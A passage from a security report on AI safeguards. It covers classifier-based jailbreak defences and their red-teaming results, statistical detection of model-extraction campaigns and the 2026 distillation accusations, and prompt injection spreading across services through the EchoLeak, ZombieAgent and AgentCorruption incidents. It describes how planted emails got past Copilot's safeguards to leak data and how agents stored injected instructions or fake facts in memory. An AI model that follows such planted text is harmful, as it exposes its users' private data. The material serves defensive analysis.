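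*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version. The earlier design used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. The new one reads the prompt, then rereads the growing answer in the context of that prompt while the model is still writing, so it can stop the answer partway through.

Running a capable classifier on every answer takes a lot of compute, so the final system works in two stages. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's activations, checks every exchange with almost no extra compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because they lead to a second check, not a refusal.

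Cunningham's team paid people to attack four versions of the system. Each attacker tried to use a single method to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a high-risk success if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk successes | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the first row |
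|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages with a probe, the final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. The one high-risk success took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Four of the 13 successes against the separate classifiers got such answers, after an average of 27 hours each.

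The order of the last three rows is uncertain because the counts are so small. With one success in 198,000 attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to about 0.028 per 1,000, above the figure measured for the oldest design. The versions also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and prizes between rounds. The drop in computation is much clearer than the improvement in security from one row to the next.

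Whether testing finds a universal jailbreak also depends on the testers. Paid participants found none against the first two-stage version, but experts outside that programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic says no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

The final system rarely disrupted honest customers' requests. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of queries. At that rate, a service with a million requests would refuse 500 of them, compared with about 10,000 for a detector with a 1% false positive rate. Some of those 500 may be real attacks, so the false positive rate could be lower than 0.05%.

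Blocking detailed help with such weapons is easier than detecting injections, because few customers have a legitimate need for it and the provider can forbid it to everyone. A successful attack must also produce the forbidden material in the answer, where the classifier can detect it even if it missed the request. An injected instruction may request something ordinary, so even a classifier that read the whole exchange could not reliably identify it without information about where each passage came from and what the user had asked for.

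Even the final system checks only one conversation at a time. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user can split a forbidden request into harmless pieces, ask for each in a separate conversation, and combine the answers. Each answer is permissible, so a filter can't detect the attack without a record of earlier conversations. They recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring as well as text checks.

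## Why can model extraction look harmless one request at a time?

Model extraction differs from splitting a forbidden request into harmless pieces, because the combined answers usually contain nothing forbidden. The provider would sell most of them to any customer and objects only to their later use in copying the model. A filter that reads one request at a time would have to predict that use from text that may contain no sign of it.

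### Why a better filter doesn't solve the problem

Suppose an attacker's queries have the same distribution as ordinary customers' queries, so that any particular text makes up the same share of both. Every test that reads one text and either flags or passes it then obeys this equation:

P(flag | extraction query) = P(flag | ordinary query)

The left side is the test's true positive rate and the right side is its false positive rate. If the provider tunes a filter to flag 1% of its customers' queries, the filter will also flag 1% of the attacker's. A larger filter, better training data or a different threshold can only change the two rates together. The theorems of Glukhov's and Ball's teams rely on assumptions about programs or cryptography, but this result assumes only that the attacker's and customers' queries have the same distribution.

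Real attackers' requests rarely match ordinary traffic exactly. When the two distributions of requests differ slightly, a test that examines one request at a time can do slightly better than chance. Its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of texts.

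The equation doesn't cover requests taken together. Anthropic received variations of the data-analyst prompt tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The requests were plausible individually but not collectively. Volume, repetition and coordination are properties of a set of requests, so a filter that keeps no record of earlier texts can't detect them.

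Reading more queries isn't always enough either. If the attacker's queries were independent of one another and had exactly the same distribution as customers' queries, a test of a thousand would fail just as a test of one would. The defender would then need other evidence, such as who sent the queries, when, and in what volume.

### A worked example

A hypothetical detector scores how unusual each query looks. Scores for ordinary queries follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for extraction queries follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 0.2, so the two curves overlap almost completely.

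To flag only 1% of ordinary queries, the provider has to set the threshold at 2.33, and the detector then flags 1.7% of extraction queries. Lowering the threshold hardly helps, because even at 0.1, where the gap between the two rates is widest, the detector flags 54% of extraction queries and 46% of ordinary ones.

If the provider averages the scores of 400 queries, random differences largely cancel out, and the standard deviation of the average falls to 1/√400, or 0.05. A threshold of 0.116 then flags 1% of harmless batches. For a batch made up entirely of extraction queries, the average is typically close to 0.2 and exceeds the threshold about 95% of the time.

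This gain depends on what else is in the batch. If only 5% of the 400 queries are for extraction, the expected average falls from 0.2 to 0.01, and so does the detection rate, back to about 1.7%. The general formula at a 1% false positive rate is:

detection rate = Φ(0.2 × *s* × √*n* − 2.33)

Here *s* is the share of extraction queries, *n* is the number of requests in the batch, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve is below *x*.

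| Requests averaged | Share that are extraction queries | Expected average score | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.2 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 100% | 0.2 | 37% |
| 400 | 100% | 0.2 | 95% |
| 400 | 50% | 0.1 | 37% |
| 400 | 5% | 0.01 | 1.7% |
| 160,000 | 5% | 0.01 | 95% |

Because *n* is under a square root and *s* is not, dividing the share by 20 multiplies the number of requests the provider needs by 400. The 160,000 requests in the last row include 8,000 extraction queries. By the time this detector raised an alarm, the attacker would have more answers than the 6,000 that Gudibande and colleagues used to copy ChatGPT's skill at one type of factual question.

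The provider can improve detection by collecting more requests, but it gains far more by choosing a batch in which a large share of the requests are the attacker's. An account's history is the obvious batch, and it works well if the attacker uses few accounts.

### Comparing whole windows of traffic

Juuti and colleagues applied this idea to model extraction in 2019 with a detector called PRADA. It measures how far each query in a stream is from its nearest neighbour and raises an alarm when those distances stop following the pattern expected of ordinary use. They built PRADA for services that classify images, where they reported that it caught every attack without a false alarm.

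In June 2026, Liu and colleagues at Florida State University found that PRADA's original rules don't carry over to text. The rules flagged 51.6% of harmless users' streams and 49.0% of attackers'. The team still looked for a shift in the whole stream, but measured it differently.

Their detector judges a traffic window, a batch of requests that may come from one account or many. It uses a small language model to turn each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings end up close together. A formula called a kernel then gives every pair of queries a similarity between 0 and 1. The detector combines these similarities into a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is:

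MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within ordinary traffic − 2 × average similarity between the two

Suppose two ordinary queries have an average similarity of 0.40. In a window of ordinary traffic, all three averages will be close to 0.40, so MMD² will be about zero. If the window contains variations on one prompt, its queries might have an average similarity of 0.70 to each other and 0.45 to ordinary traffic. MMD² is then 0.70 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.45, or 0.20. The detector can therefore detect repetition that an average of individual scores could miss, even if no query is unusual in itself.

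The provider can set the threshold without examples of attacks. Liu's team compared 1,000 pairs of ordinary batches and chose the value that 95% of the results fell below. They then compared each new window with 20 ordinary batches and averaged the results. The threshold flagged only 0.3% of harmless windows, not the expected 5% or so, because averaging makes a window's score steadier than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. With one comparison per window, the false positive rate was 5.3%.

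The team tested the detector on 14 pairings of extraction queries with ordinary ones, using windows of 1,500 queries. They adapted six older methods to the same conditions, three of which appear here:

| Detector | Harmless windows flagged | Caught at a 5% attack share | Caught at 10% | Caught at 25% | Caught at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100.0% |
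| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100.0% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The Mahalanobis method measures how far each query is from the centre of ordinary traffic and averages the distances, much like the imaginary detector above. It caught more of the most diluted attacks than MMD did, but also flagged one in seven harmless windows. SEAT counts pairs of very similar queries.

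A false positive rate of 0.3% produces far fewer false alarms when it applies per window than per request. A million harmless requests fill about 667 windows, of which the MMD detector would flag two. A filter with the same rate per request would flag 3,000 requests. But each window alarm covers 1,500 requests and doesn't show which requests were part of an attack, so an investigator still has to find out which accounts were involved.

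Window size mattered as much as the worked example suggests. On five of the pairings, detection at a 5% attack share rose from 1.2% with windows of 100 queries to 74.4% with windows of 1,500. The real attacks were easier to detect than the one in the worked example, which would be detected only 2.6% of the time with a window of 1,500 and a 5% share, so the extraction queries in the test must have differed from ordinary ones by much more than 0.2 standard deviations.

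Some extraction queries were much easier to tell apart from ordinary ones than others. At a 5% share, the MMD detector caught every attack in two pairings and only 4% in two more. One of the hard pairings combined extraction queries made from Wikipedia text with the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ. When the extraction queries were random text instead, the detector caught 90.7%. At a 10% share, the average across the 14 pairings was 93.7%, but the detector caught over 99% of attacks in 12 of them and only 61% and 51% in the other two.

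### What public test data leave unproved

To represent ordinary traffic, Liu's team mostly used public research datasets, such as film reviews, news items and reading-comprehension questions. Only one pairing used messages that people had sent to a chatbot, all about medicine. A provider's live traffic also contains computer code, dozens of languages and long agent sessions full of tool results, which the team acknowledge they did not cover.

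The collections are also small. There were six false alarms in 2,100 harmless test windows, but the windows were far from independent. BoolQ has only about 16,000 questions, and the team drew 50 windows of 1,500 from the fifth it had held back, so those windows must overlap heavily. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a low false positive rate than it would be if each window contained separate traffic.

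Differences between honest customers cause a deeper problem. In the worked example, every customer drew queries from the same pool, but a law firm and a games studio send different kinds of queries. Suppose accounts' long-run averages vary around the expected value with a standard deviation of 0.1, for customers and attackers alike. To flag only 1% of harmless accounts after 400 queries, the provider must raise the threshold from 0.116 to 0.26, which cuts the detection rate from 95% to about 30%. Even an unlimited number of queries would raise the detection rate only to 37%, because lasting differences between accounts don't average out.

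A window detector also needs a clean reference record of ordinary traffic. When extraction queries made up 1% of the reference in Liu's team's tests, detection at a 5% attack share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. At 5% contamination, the detector flagged 62.7% of harmless windows, because ordinary traffic no longer resembled the reference. A provider that has unknowingly served an attacker for months may have a contaminated record. Honest use also changes over time, so even a clean reference goes out of date.

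Attackers can also adapt to evade detection. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, adaptation reduced detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70%, but it also lowered the copied model's accuracy on its task from 76.4% to 67.4%. Liu and colleagues warn that a more capable attacker might lose less accuracy.

On the other hand, the detector uses only the text of queries. A provider also knows when each request arrived, which account sent it, how the customer paid and which network it came from. The results are best read as showing what text alone can reveal about a window of queries, on data that are in some ways easier to classify than live traffic but lack this other information.

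### The campaigns of 2026

Providers and governments described several real extraction campaigns in 2026. In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* also reports that Google said the next day it had disrupted attempts to copy Gemini, including a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make the model reveal its reasoning.

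Anthropic reported far larger numbers on 23 February, when it accused three Chinese companies of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek's prompts focused on reasoning, and some had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. Such grades can be used as rewards in reinforcement learning. The other two companies focused on coding and tool use.

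Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. This lowers the attacker's share of the traffic, as in the last rows of the worked example.

In April, a White House memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Two months later, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology group Alibaba of the largest known distillation attack on its models, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026).

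Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A news story on the site of the radio station WDEZ puts Anthropic's newer figures for Alibaba at more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 accounts. Anthropic named seven Chinese labs, including the phone maker Xiaomi.

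Anthropic also said in the September report that Moonshot had silently forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as Kimi's, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

On 30 September, OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an attempt, begun in the first week of July, to extract reasoning that customers aren't supposed to see. The operators got the model to reproduce this reasoning without breaking the company's encryption or reaching stored conversations. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI found 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the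 campaign, there were 15,000 suspicious users. The company has since fixed the flaw the operators used.

Dividing the requests by the accounts shows how much evidence a provider would have if it judged each account separately:

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, as reported in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 over the whole period |
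| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 850 in a day |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 in ten days |
| Hidden reasoning, OpenAI | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 in two days |

Accounts differed from these averages, and some probably carried other traffic too, but the averages suggest that the campaigns need different methods of detection. At 850 requests a day, an Alibaba account would pass the worked example's 400 queries before midday. In that example, averaging over four requests would catch an account only 2.7% of the time, so OpenAI had to find something that thousands of accounts had in common.

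The forwarded requests come closest to the case of equal distributions. Real people wrote them for their own purposes, and the wrongdoing was in how the requests were routed, so even a perfect reader of the text would find no sign of extraction. Kimi's users may ask about different subjects than Claude's or write in Chinese more often, but blocking people on that basis would also block honest customers.

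The hidden-reasoning campaign fits the argument less well. OpenAI never meant to release that reasoning, so a request for it is illegitimate whoever sends it, much like a jailbreak. Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it could recognise a pattern in the prompts themselves. Per-request filters are therefore of some use against this kind of extraction, but much less against someone buying ordinary answers.

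Extraction spread across many accounts would still be hard to detect by watching a provider's traffic as a whole. Suppose a provider handled a billion requests a day. Alibaba's busiest day would then make up 0.3% of the traffic, and the detector in the worked example would need about 44 million requests to find it, which the provider would receive in about an hour. But the average score would have moved by only 0.0006 standard deviations, and the start of a school term could easily move it further.

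### Who blames whom, and on what evidence

A provider can often tell that many accounts are working together without knowing who controls them. Resellers make it harder to identify who is in control, since the name on an account is either the reseller's or fake. People in China who just want to use Claude may buy access from the same resellers.

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence. It reports that the accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, and that it traced them to particular researchers through request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the campaign's timing with the company's published product plans. It also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its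 traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

These are good types of evidence, and Anthropic says other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their platforms. But it published only descriptions of the evidence, so outsiders can't check them against the records. Metadata and payment details can identify a person more convincingly than traffic patterns, because two unrelated companies building coding agents might both switch to a better model the day it's released.

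OpenAI made a narrower claim with less support. It said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, and that it didn't know whether all the activity was related. Johnson points out that the company gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot. When his publication, CyberScoop, asked for more, OpenAI declined "for security reasons". That may be fair, since the evidence could show attackers what to avoid, but readers have only OpenAI's word that Moonshot was involved.

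The broadest accusation comes from the US government. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also allege that MiniMax used prompt injection to make Anthropic's coding agent treat itself as a MiniMax product.

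The entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models they copied and the skills they wanted, but not the account records or traffic data behind the lists. Some details are also hard to reconcile. According to the advisory, DeepSeek used a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates and the list can't both be right as written. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and adapt. These slips don't refute the main accusation, which agrees with what the companies had reported separately, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

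The agencies recommend that providers watch for accounts that use far more than their subscriptions would suggest, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and individual accounts with the traffic of a large business. As in the worked example, none of these signs appears in the text of a single request.

There have been few replies to the accusations. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, but Johnson's story included no reply. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) that in July talks with the United States, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. It is one, and the US agencies also call it legitimate and useful, but this defense doesn't address the specific complaint about fraudulent accounts and the use of a competitor's model without permission.

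### How much does distillation explain?

The agencies describe distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, and call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the extracted data. Anthropic makes the slightly weaker claim that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models.

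Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's February post, disputes this. It argues that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on the company's next model. Moonshot's and MiniMax's volumes were larger. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, their combined total would be 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the set of example answers used to train Olmo 3, an open American model. That much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

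But the number of tokens is a crude measure of how much a student model benefits. Researchers have often found that answers from a stronger model unexpectedly make the student worse, and working out how to use them is a research problem. The best models also depend increasingly on reinforcement learning, where another model's answers can't replace a model's own attempts. Interconnects cites the Chinese labs' published research as evidence that they do reinforcement learning well. It concludes that distillation helps them, partly by making up for a shortage of chips, but isn't a crucial factor.

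Part of that argument is now out of date. At the same number of tokens per exchange, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would contain between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, roughly ten times the February estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax. The dismissal of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges also looks too quick, since DeepSeek transferred much of R1's reasoning to smaller models with 800,000 samples, and Muennighoff's team got a large improvement from 1,000. However, those models started far behind the ones they learned from, and a company whose model is already close to the best has less to gain from each example. The point about reinforcement learning still holds because it doesn't depend on volume.

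Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* takes the opposing view and calls for sanctions. It argues that China's apparent efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone" and cites the Brookings Institution's view that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs get so close to American models with far less computing power. Yet it concedes that the benefit of any one campaign is hard to measure from outside and probably varies with the skill being copied and the lab copying it. Its position is therefore closer to that of Interconnects than its policy proposals suggest, since both accept that distillation helps but cannot say how much.

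People with inside knowledge disagree as well. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Most participants also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. The Interconnects article is by someone who works on Olmo, whose training also used text generated by other models.

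The disagreement is about what the Chinese models would be like without the extracted answers. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without those answers and compare the results. Only the accused companies have the data and training methods to do that. The accusers can count what left their servers, but they can't see which answers a competitor kept, how it used them or what else it trained on. A hidden association like those Ma and colleagues plant in a model's reasoning could show that a competitor had trained on particular outputs, but not how much they improved its model.

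## How does an injection travel from one service to the next?

An injection can spread over several services, unlike an extraction campaign, which spreads its queries over many accounts but gets its answers from the same few models. Untrusted text enters through one service, a model with access to private data reads it in a second, and the effect appears in a third. Different companies may run the three services, and each company receives only requests its service is built to accept.

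### Entry, data and outlet

Suppose the housing association gives its repairs manager an assistant that can read her email, look up tenants' records and write to a calendar that contractors can also read. A contractor emails her a quote containing an indirect injection, an instruction for the assistant to put tenants' phone numbers in the calendar. She then asks the assistant to book the job.

The contractor gets the phone numbers even though each service's check works as designed. The mail service delivers the quote because it comes from a real address and carries no virus. The records system returns the phone numbers because the request has the manager's authorisation. The calendar accepts the new entry because the assistant has permission to write entries.

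In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post about a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send information out. If the housing association removed any one of the three, this theft would fail. For example, if only staff could read the calendar, the phone numbers would stay inside the organisation.

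The combination is common because it also makes an assistant useful. *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026), an overview by The Next Web, points out that connectors, which link an assistant to outside services such as Gmail and Slack, supply all three parts by default.

An injection with a goal other than theft may not need a way to send data out. The contractor who wanted the delays left out of a building report needed only a way to get an instruction to the model and a tenant who trusted the summary. An agent that can delete files can also do damage without sending anything to anyone.

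### The confused deputy

Programmers met this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers used its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file where the compiler should write debugging information. The compiler also recorded statistics about its use in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

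Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the place for the compiler to write debugging information. The customer had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy traces the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it. The compiler "has no way to keep them apart", so he calls it a confused deputy. The code that wrote the debugging file was originally correct and became unsafe only when someone gave the compiler the extra permission.

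The obvious fixes caused new problems. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, while blocking the whole directory would have prevented legitimate uses. Each new permission created security holes in programs that had been safe, and each new restriction broke programs that people relied on. When Hardy last wrote down the rule for opening a file, it had 14 ANDs and ORs. Tymshare then let the compiler state which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two.

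In the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C applies Hardy's term to language models. The term fits the repairs manager's assistant, which has her authority while reading the contractor's text. But the assistant is in a worse position than the compiler. The compiler's programmers knew at every line whether it was writing statistics or a customer's output, and only lacked a way to pass that information to the operating system. A language model calculates its output from the whole token sequence, so a tool call contains no reliable record of whose words led to it. Asking the model whose authority it is using doesn't solve this, because the planted text can influence the answer too.

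### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Researchers at the start-up Aim Security spent about three months working out how it operated, according to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. In January 2025 they found that an outsider could steal a company's data by emailing one of its employees. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft.

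*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the team's own account, describes how Copilot handles an employee's question. Copilot searches the company's data through an interface called Microsoft Graph, including the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history. It adds the results to the request and passes it to a language model, which at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4.

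Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could send an employee an email. A later search could put that email in the same request as confidential documents. The model could then follow instructions in the email and include confidential details in its answer. Displaying the answer was enough to send those details to a server outside the company.

The researchers called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open a link or approve anything. Goldman describes Copilot as reading email in the background. However, in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public information, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume that the employee at least occasionally asks Copilot for something. On their account, the employee had to use Copilot normally but didn't have to make a mistake.

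Microsoft had installed several safeguards, and the researchers got past four of them:

| Safeguard | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Classifier for cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA) | Keep planted instructions from reaching the model |
| Link redaction | Remove links to outside websites from answers |
| Content security policy | Limit the sites from which the employee's browser may load material |
| Source references | Show the employee which documents an answer drew on |

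The four safeguards separately checked the incoming text, the links, the browser's connections and the list of sources. In the published accounts, none of them compared where an email came from with how confidential the documents beside it were.

Ravia calls this missing comparison the core of the attack and proposes the name "LLM scope violation" for cases where instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to a program with few privileges that uses a more powerful program to reach protected files, which is Hardy's confused deputy. He argues that a narrow name helps defenders, because programmers developed a specific protection against stack overflows only after separating them from other memory errors. Aim sold protection against scope violations, so it had a commercial reason to promote the term. The term is still useful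 because it draws attention to a combination of sources, which a company can record, rather than to the wording, as "prompt injection" does.

The official record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), instead describes EchoLeak as "Ai command injection" and places it in the general category for injection flaws, which also includes SQL injection. The category's name refers to failing to neutralise "special elements" in text. An injection in ordinary English doesn't need any, so the category gives developers little help in fixing the flaw.

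The data at risk included anything in Copilot's context, such as earlier chats, retrieved files and messages, and details that Copilot loads in advance, like the user's name. Copilot could read only what the employee was allowed to read, so an email to a finance director could have exposed more than the same email to a trainee.

No customer is known to have lost data. Microsoft told Goldman that it had dealt with the problem before it affected customers, and the US government's assessment in the official record, dated 14 June 2025, lists no exploitation. Adir Gruss, co-founder of Aim, which found the problem, told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk, but that there was no evidence anyone had been targeted. Outsiders can do little to check this, because employees would have noticed almost nothing and Microsoft ran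 the services that would have recorded an attack.

The repair took about five months by Gruss's count. Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the complete fix to May, and both companies announced the flaw on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install because Microsoft made the changes on its own servers. Gruss called the delay unusually long and attributed part of it to finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining the problem to them.

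Accounts differ on how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral say that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical before it. Willison calls it an extended variant of data thefts that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. Willison gives the better history, but many of the earlier demonstrations needed more help from the user, whereas in EchoLeak an employee who followed every security rule could still have exposed the company's data.

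Gruss also warned that other companies' agents, such as Salesforce's Agentforce, might have the same weakness. In September 2026, Poireault reported in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that researchers had found a set of weaknesses in Agentforce, called SalesBleed, that exposed customer records through prompt injection.

### Two later incidents

EchoLeak worked within a single conversation. Zvika Babo, a researcher at the security company Radware, found a flaw in ChatGPT that could let an attack continue after a conversation ended. He called it ZombieAgent and reported it to OpenAI in September 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, it affected users who had connected ChatGPT to services such as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub.

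The attack again began with an email, which ChatGPT read when the user asked for help with the inbox. Babo showed that the planted instructions could also persist, so ChatGPT kept leaking the user's later conversations. Radware (2026) describes this as manipulation of the assistant's memory. A user could therefore delete the email and start a new chat without ending the attack.

OpenAI had strengthened its protections after Radware reported an earlier flaw, ShadowLeak, but Babo found them insufficient. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* dates OpenAI's patch to 16 December, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026. Radware also warned of a "worm-like" campaign that could spread inside organisations by itself. Babo demonstrated a way for the attack to spread, but that is not evidence that criminals ever ran such a campaign.

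In October 2026 Zenity Labs, another security research group, disclosed an attack that spread between agents on AgentCore, a platform where Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers run their agents. In *AgentCorruption*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that one message to a publicly accessible agent was enough to obtain its credentials, the digital keys that identify it to other AWS services. With these, an attacker could reach every AgentCore agent in the same customer account and region. The exposed material included source code, private conversations, agents' memories and stored API keys.

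Only the opening message in this attack needed to influence a model. After that, the attacker had genuine credentials, and the other services accepted them as designed. Because the default permissions were broad, one agent's mistake could expose all the others. Cornelißen notes that cloud security teams have known this pattern for years, but that it now takes very little to start such an attack. AWS has made the first step harder since February and, according to Zenity, narrowed the default permissions between June and the end of September. AWS does not consider the issue a vulnerability.

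| Incident | Entry point | Private data | Outlet | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email to an employee | Files, messages and chats in Copilot's context | Copilot's answer, when the employee's software displayed it | Fixed on Microsoft's servers in May 2025 |
| ZombieAgent | Email in a connected inbox | Data from connected services, and later conversations | Requests from OpenAI's servers | Patched in December 2025 |
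| AgentCorruption | Chat message to a public agent | Other agents' code, conversations, memories and keys | Direct access with the agent's credentials | First step made harder from February 2026, default permissions narrowed by the end of September |

In all three cases, an input detector had one chance to scan the attacker's original text. Its designers could make that scan more accurate, but much of the harm came from later steps, where the detector had no attack text to scan. For example, once an attacker had the AWS credentials, they could send further requests without going through a model.

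### What a check on one text leaves out

A request to add tenants' phone numbers to a calendar entry may be ordinary work if the repairs manager writes it and only her staff can read the calendar, but it is an attack if a contractor writes it and contractors can read the result. Because the wording is the same in both cases, a detector would also need information about who wrote the request, what the assistant may read on the manager's behalf, and who will receive the output.

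An assistant acts under its user's name, so a service that receives its request can confirm that the account is genuine without learning whether the user wanted the action. In August 2026, the Israeli technology news site CTech reported on Zenity's demonstrations against agents that operate a web browser. The agents followed planted instructions using the user's identity, permissions and connected accounts.

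The destination is often unknown when the detector runs. The manager's assistant reads the contractor's quote before it looks up any records or chooses where to write. A detector could take the list of the assistant's tools as input, but whether the quote leads to a harmless calendar entry or a leak depends on what the model does next.

The origin of a text, or its provenance, is the easiest of these facts to establish at the start. The mail service can record that the quote came from outside the housing association. But that information has to stay attached as the assistant copies, summarises and stores the text, and it is easy to lose. If the assistant combines five emails into one paragraph, an "external" label could apply to the whole paragraph, part of it, or one word that changed the meaning of the rest.

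Memory makes the loss worse. The Next Web describes a July 2026 study in which researchers sent emails containing planted instructions to an inbox connected to a personal agent. In more than half of the cases, the agent saved the instructions in its long-term memory without warning the user. The researchers wrote the emails and set up the account themselves, so the figure measures what a prepared attacker can achieve, not how often such attacks happen.

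Planted text can be stored as a fact instead of an instruction. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes work by the security company Forcepoint in which an agent saves hidden text from a web page to its memory. The agent may retrieve the text weeks later for an unrelated task and treat it as true. Suppose the manager's assistant stores a note that a contractor's bank details have changed. When it later prepares a payment, an input detector would receive a short factual statement from the assistant's own memory. A known-answer test would pass the note because it contains no command, and a classifier trained on attempts to override instructions would probably pass it too.

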